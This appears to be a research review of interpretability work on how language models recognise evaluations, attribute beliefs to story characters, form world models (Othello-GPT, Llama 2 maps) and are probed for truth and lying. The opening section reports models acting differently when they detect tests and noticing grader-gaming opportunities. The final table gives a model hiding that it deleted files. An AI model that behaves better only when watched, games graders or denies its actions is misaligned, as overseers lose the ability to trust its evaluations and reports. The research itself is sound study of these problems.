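A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested this in Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing internal directions associated with being tested, being monitored and pretending to be aligned. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's system card (the safety report published with a model), the model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were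 limited.

The first result is a reason to discount some of the model's refusals in tests, but there is another explanation. Steering against recognition may also make a model less suspicious of requests in general, and therefore easier to misuse whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The summary also reports that recognition and misaligned behaviour tended to rise together across six steering conditions. One would expect the opposite if recognition restrained misaligned behaviour, though six conditions are too few to be conclusive.

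In other cases, recognising that it is being evaluated seems to affect how a model presents its work more than what it does. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader. This awareness was linked to more hedging and more displays of openness, but not to changes in the code.

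Results from open models suggest that decoding a model's recognition of a test is a poor way to judge how much that recognition influences its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the recognition decodable in all six models tested. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training, it was already present before any training as an assistant. The decoded signal grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and then stayed stable, but the effect of steering kept growing at every stage.

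### How descriptions of activations can be wrong

Natural language autoencoders learn to write descriptions that identify an activation, which doesn't require explaining it correctly. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score much, as long as its wording doesn't push the rebuilt activation far from the original.

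Experiments support this concern. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent alternatives with one to four falsified claims only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims about the input, and they recommend relying on themes that recur across several tokens rather than on single statements.

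A recurring theme can still be misinterpreted. Šekrst and Geld object that a state which responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass all the checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran, because it would be more active in tests than in real use and less active on prompts rewritten to be more realistic. Lie detectors face a similar problem when they respond to some other property of the text.

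The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number but was told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It usually gave an even number. The researchers edited a description, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, and used the edit to steer the model as they had with the rhymes. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no mention of them. The state the description identified therefore influences the choice. As Šekrst and Geld point out, that state could still be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about being graded. The result is also fragile, because the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

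Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth about when a model thinks it is being tested. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every set of questions they tried.

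They then tested three methods of predicting the symbol from earlier activations, but did not test natural language autoencoders. On four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, the best version of a method that translates activations into likely words had 0.717, and models trained to answer questions about activations had 0.632. The researchers chose the best version of each method after seeing the results, so even these modest scores are somewhat inflated.

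A direction can control a behaviour without predicting it well. One direction predicted the symbol no better than chance on a set of prompts (AUC 0.443), but steering along it raised the symbol's rate on those prompts from 4.8% to 45.7%, and steering against it eliminated the symbol.

The symbol isn't a perfect label either. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 6.3% of answers on a test of harmful tool use, even when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. Some apparent detector errors may therefore be cases where the model recognised a test and omitted the symbol.

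Natural language autoencoders can recover information that a model doesn't report reliably. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts about documents, such as the writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. The method was less successful at explaining behaviour. Longer training and better designs did not improve its ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The paper also cites a study in which predictions about the effects of changing a prompt were no better with such methods than with the transcript alone.

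If an interpretability description mentions a test, that is a good reason to run the evaluation again with more realistic prompts. Any change in the model's behaviour is better evidence than the description for judging whether the model would have behaved worse if it had not recognised the test.

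## Belief attribution: tracking what a character thinks

Models often have to work out what someone else thinks, for example when they answer questions about a story. Belief attribution is one part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. Here, a system attributes beliefs if its answers about a character follow the evidence available to that character. The answers should change when the character sees something new, but not when the world changes without the character knowing.

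The standard test of belief attribution is the false-belief task. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child then has to say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. Sally didn't see the move, so the correct answer to the second question is the table, even though the child knows the sandwich is under the couch. If she had seen it, the child could answer both questions by saying where the sandwich is. Psychologists therefore take the answer "the table" as evidence that the child represents Sally's belief as distinct from reality.

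Passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence of belief tracking in a machine than in a person. A program could pass by naming an object's first location whenever someone left the room, without representing what anyone believes. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it computes them in the same way.

### The popcorn bag

Michal Kosinski made the first prominent claim that language models pass false-belief tests. He reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of these tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not recall the answers. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly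 predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it.

Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate.

Kosinski's result supports the claim that models match people's answers on new stories of a familiar form, but it doesn't show that those answers depend on what the character can see. When Ullman altered a story so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer, which is good evidence that it had not properly relied on what Sam could see. The unchanged answer doesn't show that the model can't represent a false belief, because the altered story also requires it to infer from the word "transparent" that Sam sees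 the popcorn.

Many of the errors seem to come from the extra step of working out what transparency implies. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study in which Pi and colleagues spelled this out for the models, which then got many of the altered stories right. Millière and Rathkopf warn about this kind of extra demand. People also do worse on the altered stories, as Hu and colleagues point out, but the models did much worse than people.

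### Two perspectives in the attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contains almond milk, or that it contains oat milk, and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

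This design rules out some simple cues. The two labels agree when Noor sees the swap and are opposite when she doesn't. A head that encoded only which milk the statement named, or only whether Noor was watching, would leave the second probe at chance. A linear probe would also fail on a head that encoded both separately, so the model must already have combined them.

Many heads allowed the probe to predict whether the statement was true. Most did not allow it to predict Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers did, with more than 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that both the truth and a character's belief can also be decoded from LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video as well as text.

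However, Mistral-7B answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true but only 33% when it was false, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The researchers steered the most informative heads along a direction that marks a statement as true for the character and false in reality, to test whether the decoded information could improve the answers.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
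|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most informative, because a model that stopped reporting reality would do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Mistral-7B got both versions of a story right almost twice as often under steering, so it could distinguish them better than its normal answers suggested. Steering DeepSeek-7B mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Steering Mistral-7B along random directions, or along the direction that best predicted the character's belief alone, had almost no effect.

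Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues later probed for the same two perspectives in more models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the true state could still be decoded after irrelevant changes to the prompt, but representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to such changes. Larger and fine-tuned models did better. The activations thus show a brittleness like the one Ullman found in behaviour, though showing that one causes the other would require an intervention.

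### How a model finds Bob's beer

Probes show that a belief is available but not how the model arrives at it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B using activation patching. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the prompt asks what Bob believes the bottle contains. The researchers found that the model places matching marks at two points in the text, so that attention at the later point can find the earlier one and retrieve what is stored there. They call this a lookback.

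1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Bob" and "bottle" encode that these are the first character and the first object. Those at "Carla" and "cup" encode that they are the second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the model has copied the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they act as an address. The same activation also records that beer is the first drink.
3. When the model reads the question, it copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the last token of the prompt, a colon. They match the address at "beer", so attention retrieves the mark "first drink".
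4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds this mark but not yet the word "beer".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the mark to look back again and retrieves "beer" itself.

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from a wrong answer. The researchers took a story whose right answer was "coffee", the second drink, and replaced the activation at the colon with one from a story whose right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which means that the activation already held the word. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the story the model was reading.

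Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers patched activations from such a story into one where Bob could not see her, to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink in Carla's cup. Patching the sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both, which would be expected if two marks have to match. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves.

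The experiments show the mechanism under favourable conditions. The prompt explained how characters form beliefs, and the researchers analysed only stories that the model got right. Each character fills a single container once, so the characters are either right about a drink or ignorant of it, never mistaken. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, the collection that contains Noor's story and includes false beliefs. Still, the first two lookbacks are a general way to track who did what to which object, and only the visibility lookback deals specifically with what a character could know.

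### One slot for belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model stores two beliefs when a probe can decode both what a character believes and what is true. The researchers used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Their models could answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the facts.

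The researchers trained a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, so that swapping only this part between two prompts would make the model give the other prompt's colour. If the model stores belief and reality separately, a subspace trained on questions about belief should have little effect on questions about reality. In three models, however, subspaces trained on one kind of question kept 87 to 95% of their effect when applied to the other. The subspace, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, therefore holds a colour without recording whether it is the believed colour or the real one.

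The model chooses between Anna's belief and reality at the end of the question, in a component the researchers call a router. They took this component from a prompt about someone's belief that a different object had a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the true colour. The answer always changed to "blue", as Anna believed, and never to the colour from the other prompt, so the component selects the belief without supplying its content. Removing it from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

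A probe on the colour words could nevertheless identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna or the sentence about reality. The swaps show that the part of the activation that controls the answer does not include this source information, so the model seems to keep both colours in the same format and to select one when it reads the question. The probe result alone might have suggested that the model labels "blue" as Anna's belief and "red" as fact, and uses those labels to answer.

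The decodable label may still help the model answer a question about Anna by guiding attention to "blue" rather than "red", much as the address at "beer" guides attention in a lookback. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may correspond to the marks that a lookback copies to the end of the question, but they have not tested the attention link. They also used few sentence templates and tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

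The result also affects whether the probe for the true state should be described as reading the model's own belief, as Zhu and colleagues do. In the experiments with Anna, reality is one of two perspectives that a question can select. Whether a model's own statements match its internal state is a separate question.

### Newer models and altered stories

Behavioural results have improved since Ullman's test, but unevenly. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages in which someone moves an object while another character is either present or away. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had been present. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average across models was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for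 people. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for a tenfold increase in model size. The sample left out the leading commercial models, so the results show what language training can produce in open models of moderate size, not the best that current models can do.

Both people and models favoured the old location more when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The verb "thinks" can suggest that a belief is false, so some success on false-belief passages may come from responding to the verb rather than from tracking what John saw.

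de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to models that reason in writing, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. These models got most of the stories right, including one about a see-through shoebox full of toys with "nike shoes" on its label. Claude did worse with its reasoning turned off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and writes the misleading label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach.

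Almost every model failed on two alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. The flower is in plain view, so the intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase. All the models got this wrong. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and chose the chest. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 reached half marks.

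As with the popcorn bag, the model seems to have recognised a familiar plot and missed the detail that changes the answer. However, readers are also told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and they might take the question to be about the moment before he looks around. De Haan and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with people, so it isn't clear how many people would choose the suitcase.

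Scores on false-belief questions alone can also mislead, because a model that assumed every character was mistaken would do very well on them. De Haan and colleagues cite results from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally–Anne stories, on which OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones.

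Hu and colleagues regard the validity of belief-attribution tests as unsettled. A model can give the right answer without tracking what a character believes. It might predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there, and a company can train its model on published failures without changing how the model solves such problems. Wrong answers can also mislead, because harder stories demand more memory, vocabulary and physical reasoning. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state these extra demands, control for them, and test people on the same items.

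### Does a brittle mechanism track beliefs?

Suppose a model has a mechanism like the lookback that works on standard stories but gives wrong answers when the bag is transparent. One could deny that this mechanism tracks beliefs. Tracking a belief means following the character's evidence however the story conveys it, and a mechanism that responds to "did not see" but not to a transparent bag may only be following phrases. It would also not be as uniform as Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to be.

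One could also say that the mechanism tracks beliefs correctly but sometimes receives the wrong input. Someone who didn't know the word "transparent" would also say that Sam expects chocolate, and nobody would conclude that this person doesn't understand beliefs. Pi and colleagues got better results by explaining transparency, which supports this answer.

The internal studies don't yet settle the disagreement over where the failure occurs, because their stories state outright who sees what. In one of Steele and colleagues' prompts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. The stories that models fail on instead require them to infer what a character can see. A model can therefore have a mechanism that uses stated visibility well and still fail to infer visibility.

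Activation patching could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could take the activations that encode visibility from a story in which someone sees that a mislabelled bag contains nuts, and insert them into the transparent popcorn bag story. If the model then answered "popcorn", its belief mechanism would be working and the error would be in its inference from transparency. If it still answered "chocolate", and the same patch worked on standard stories, the mechanism would depend on the standard plot. An answer of "nuts" would mean that the patch had also carried over the contents of the other bag. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that some models track what a character has seen when the story states it explicitly.

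## World models: board positions and maps decoded from activations

When a story says that Carol saw Anna paint a cup blue, a model can follow Carol's belief by keeping track of what the text states. Other texts determine a situation without describing it, as a list of the moves in a board game determines where every piece is. If a network trained on such lists works out the position internally, researchers say it has a world model.

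### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the input that the network receives about it, and f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, so that f₁(α(w)) is the activation there. The layer contains a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

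holds to a good approximation, where φ is a simple description of the world and g is a simple function that reads this description off the activation. For a board game, α(w) is the list of moves so far, φ(w) is the position on the board, and g is a probe, usually a linear one so that it can't calculate the board by itself. The definition covers only the current state, so the network doesn't need to simulate what would happen after a move.

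This definition concerns activations, so perfect behaviour isn't enough to satisfy it. A program that looked up the sequence of moves in a table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without having a model of the game.

Further conditions exclude information that merely passes through the network. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same description directly from the input. This condition is stricter than it sounds because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world's geography. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output either. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines the whole output.

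A network that uses local rules may or may not have a world model under this definition. One such rule is "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 has probably changed hands". If the network used such rules to pick its next move directly, it would have no world model. But it might instead combine many of them to represent the whole board in its activations, which would count as a world model because the definition doesn't restrict how the network computes the board.

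### A network trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves requires calculating which discs each move flips.

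In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares represented by arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that B4 lies next to C4. In new games, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was only 0.02%.

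They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. In the best layer, a nonlinear probe, which is itself a small network, was wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time, so even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer.

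To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe read a different disc there. They had to do this in several layers, because the network partly restored the original board after each adjustment. They then compared the network's top moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both illegal and missing moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

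The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the best evidence against a lookup table, which would have no entry for such boards.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Because the linear probes had performed poorly, it was unclear how the network stored the board, and the nonlinear probe might have been doing part of the calculation itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had performed poorly because of the labels used. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy when trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

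The reason is easiest to see with signs. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = s × t

Suppose the activations contain s, which encodes whether a piece belongs to the player to move, and t, which encodes whose turn it is, each as 1 or −1. The piece's colour is their product, which a linear probe can't compute because it can only take a weighted sum. Over many positions, s matches the colour only half the time, so s alone doesn't predict it. A nonlinear probe can combine s and t, and Nanda suspects in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the 2022 probe did this. The relative coding suits the network's task better than coding by colour, because the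 network plays both sides and swapping all the colours in a position gives the other player the same legal moves.

The new coding also made the edits much simpler. Adding a single vector to each layer changed a disc's owner and reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the elaborate earlier method. The linear probes' failure was therefore little evidence about the network, because the researchers had tested for the wrong property.

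### A board assembled from partial rules

Othello-GPT can't find the position as a person would, by updating the board after each move. Each layer can only use results from lower layers, so each update would have to happen in a higher layer than the last. The network has only eight layers, and a game has up to 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, suggests that it works out the state of the board using many local rules. For example, one neuron in an early layer is active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the activations towards "theirs" (belonging to the player who just moved) for B4, C4 and D4. This is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may already belong to the player about to move. Later layers then correct the mistake.

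The researchers found 610 neurons in the later layers that almost perfectly detect disc patterns that make one particular move legal. However, removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the move's probability by only 1.5% on average. Either the network has many overlapping ways to find a legal move, or these neurons matter less than their accuracy suggests. The researchers' best guess is that the network uses many independent rules, but they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

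The distinction between a "bag of heuristics" and an algorithm is less sharp than it seems, so the label doesn't rule out a world model. One reply to the report points out that a program for checking legal moves would also look like unrelated local checks if it ran them all in parallel. If a short description could generate the whole list of rules, the list might amount to an algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later student project, defines rules for flips by a direction and the number of discs to flip before a given square. This scheme is short, even if the network has to store each rule separately.

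Probes can be accurate even when the network doesn't faithfully simulate the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer Othello network, which has too few layers to work through the flips in order.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them reached up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and the models learned similar board features. This makes it unlikely that the 2022 result was an accident of one design or training run. The results don't establish how much each model relies on the board when it chooses a move.

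### A board on which no disc is ever flipped

An untrained network is an easy baseline for a probe to beat, because its activations scramble the list of moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) used a harder one, a classifier that did not calculate any flips. Its input was who had played on each square and how long ago, which is equivalent to a board where every disc keeps its original colour. The classifier got about 80% of squares right, mostly because such a board shows exactly which squares are empty. Its accuracy on occupied squares was about 65%.

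| Labels for each square | Board without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | 89% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 99% | 98% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than the board without flips, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network computes the position. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between that board's score and a perfect score. When Garg gave a linear classifier the activations as well as the moves, its accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs" but not at all for black and white.

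The nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45% of the gap, but Garg trained these probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues had used. The original probe, with an error of 1.7%, would close about nine-tenths of the gap measured against the same baseline. The re-analysis therefore weakens the evidence from one set of linear probes but does not undermine the main claim from 2022.

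### Different routes to the same place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test for a world model using only the model's outputs. They start from the premise that a high rate of valid next steps can hide serious confusion about the state. Suppose a driver can turn left, turn right or go straight on at each of two crossroads. A model that confuses the two will still suggest a valid move at both. Its mistake appears only a few streets later, when it suggests a turn that doesn't exist.

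The tests therefore compare pairs of histories and look at longer continuations:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. Exactly the same continuations should be valid after both, and the test checks whether the model treats them that way.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Some continuations are then valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

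Models trained on New York taxi routes predicted valid next turns but failed these tests. Their routes also broke down when researchers forced detours. A detour brings the driver to an ordinary intersection by an unusual route, so it should have little effect on a model that relies only on the driver's location.

If a model continues two routes differently after they reach the same crossroads, something other than the location affects its output. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the model has no causally complete map of the streets. It might still have a partial map in its activations and also respond to patterns in the routes it was trained on. Probes and edits could show whether it does. But for anyone relying on the directions, the behavioural result matters more, because an accurate map in the activations helps little if the model doesn't use it after a detour.

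### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

The same problem arises in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined a model that predicts the paths of planets very accurately. To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they used an inductive bias probe, in which they gave the model a small amount of information about a new task and observed how it extrapolated. Unlike the probes above, this method doesn't read activations.

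Here the new task was to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and on the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A model that had organised its predictions around this law should follow it when extrapolating. But when the researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why this happened and reports that gravitational forces did not emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

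The result is evidence against the network having learned Newtonian mechanics, but it could still have learned another world model. Kepler described the planets' orbits geometrically before Newton explained them with forces. A network can predict a planet's next position from the shape of its orbit, so accurate prediction was never good evidence that it represented forces. It might have a good Keplerian model, which a test for forces would miss. Still, Newton's law applies to situations that a description of known orbits doesn't cover. The test also has practical value, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on inductive bias probes did better after further training on tasks that depend on the same world model.

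### Places and dates in Llama 2

Large language models learn from text about the real world, where no list of moves determines the right answer. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps in these models. They gave Llama 2 the names of places, people, creative works and news stories, and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token to predict a location or a date. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the probe explains, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

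They concluded from the high scores that the model represents space and time. Garg later asked how much of the same information a classifier could predict from spelling alone, using counts of short letter sequences in each name. The table gives the R² of the spelling classifier and of the published probes on the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Names | Spelling alone | Probe, 7 billion | Probe, 70 billion |
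|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about its location, and some of the American names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", include the state. The probes still did much better than spelling, both worldwide and in the United States, so the activations contain geographical knowledge that the names alone don't supply.

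For New York, the largest model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling classifier's, and the smaller model's score is below the classifier's. This weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models may form maps of individual cities, which they based on the largest model scoring best on New York. The place names often contain boroughs and numbers, and a larger model may just make better use of these clues. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole borough out of training, their probes located its places only slightly better than chance.

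Even the worldwide map may not be a learned world model in the strict sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use it to illustrate their worry about word counts. Texts that mention Marseille also tend to mention Toulon, so simple statistics would place the two cities near each other, and the network may have added little to those statistics. To test whether the model uses these coordinates, researchers could make an edit comparable to the Othello ones, shifting Marseille's decoded position to northern France, and then ask the model which cities are nearby and whether Paris lies to the north or south. If the answers changed together to fit the new position, the model would be using its coordinates as a map.

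### When a network uses its board only some of the time

Editing the board state in Othello-GPT's activations changes its moves to match, yet the network doesn't always seem to need the full board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares first became decodable with the layer at which the network's top moves were first all legal. If the network derived its moves from the board, the board should be decodable first. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board became decodable, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be decodable, or only the squares that make each legal move possible.

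A simpler method may work late in the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. But editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to combine a quick estimate with a later check against the board. The order of decoding alone would have suggested that it had stopped using the board.

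The network's behaviour is also uneven in rare situations. A player with no legal move has to pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, but anyone tracking the board could work them out. In Garg's sample, the network still usually chose a legal move after a pass, but it chose an illegal one in 1.33% of those positions, compared with 0.06% of all positions. Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which picks out one player's moves as long as the turns alternate. A pass breaks that pattern, which may explain the extra errors.

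Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such mixtures should be expected. In their account, a model can track the state of the world in a way that counts as understanding while also using simpler heuristics. They suggest asking which mechanism handles a given task rather than whether the model understands in general. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly treat an approximate match with their definition as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour.

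This use of the term is better than a plain yes or no, but it requires anyone who says that a network "has a world model" to specify which state the network represents, in which situations, and which outputs depend on it. The evidence supports a fairly strong claim about Othello-GPT, that in games of random legal moves it computes who owns each square and its choice of moves depends partly on the result. For Llama 2, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that the rough location of many places can be decoded from its activations when it processes their names. Neither claim is enough to predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions, such as a detour in New York, so that still has to be tested directly.

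## Truth and lying: detectors that followed other properties of the text

Researchers can check an Othello probe against the rules of the game, which determine who owns each square. No comparable rules determine whether a model is lying, because that depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to do. Several groups have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, or honest answers from deceptive ones, and some scored almost perfectly on their first tests. Later tests showed that many of these probes followed some other property that happened to accompany truth in the training examples.

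### What a lie detector might detect

When a model answers a question with "Paris is in France", the statement is true, the model takes it to be true, people commonly say it, and the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. A probe trained on such answers could learn to detect any of these properties. The table shows cases in which only some of these properties hold.

| Statement and setting | True | Taken as true by the model | Commonly said | Meant to mislead |
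|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular myth that the model learned as fact | no | yes | yes | no |
| "I don't know the answer", from a model that knows it | no | no | yes | usually |
| "The Earth is flat", in the role of a flat-earther | no | no | in that role | unclear |
| "Nobody touched those files yesterday", from a model that deleted them today | yes | yes | no | yes |

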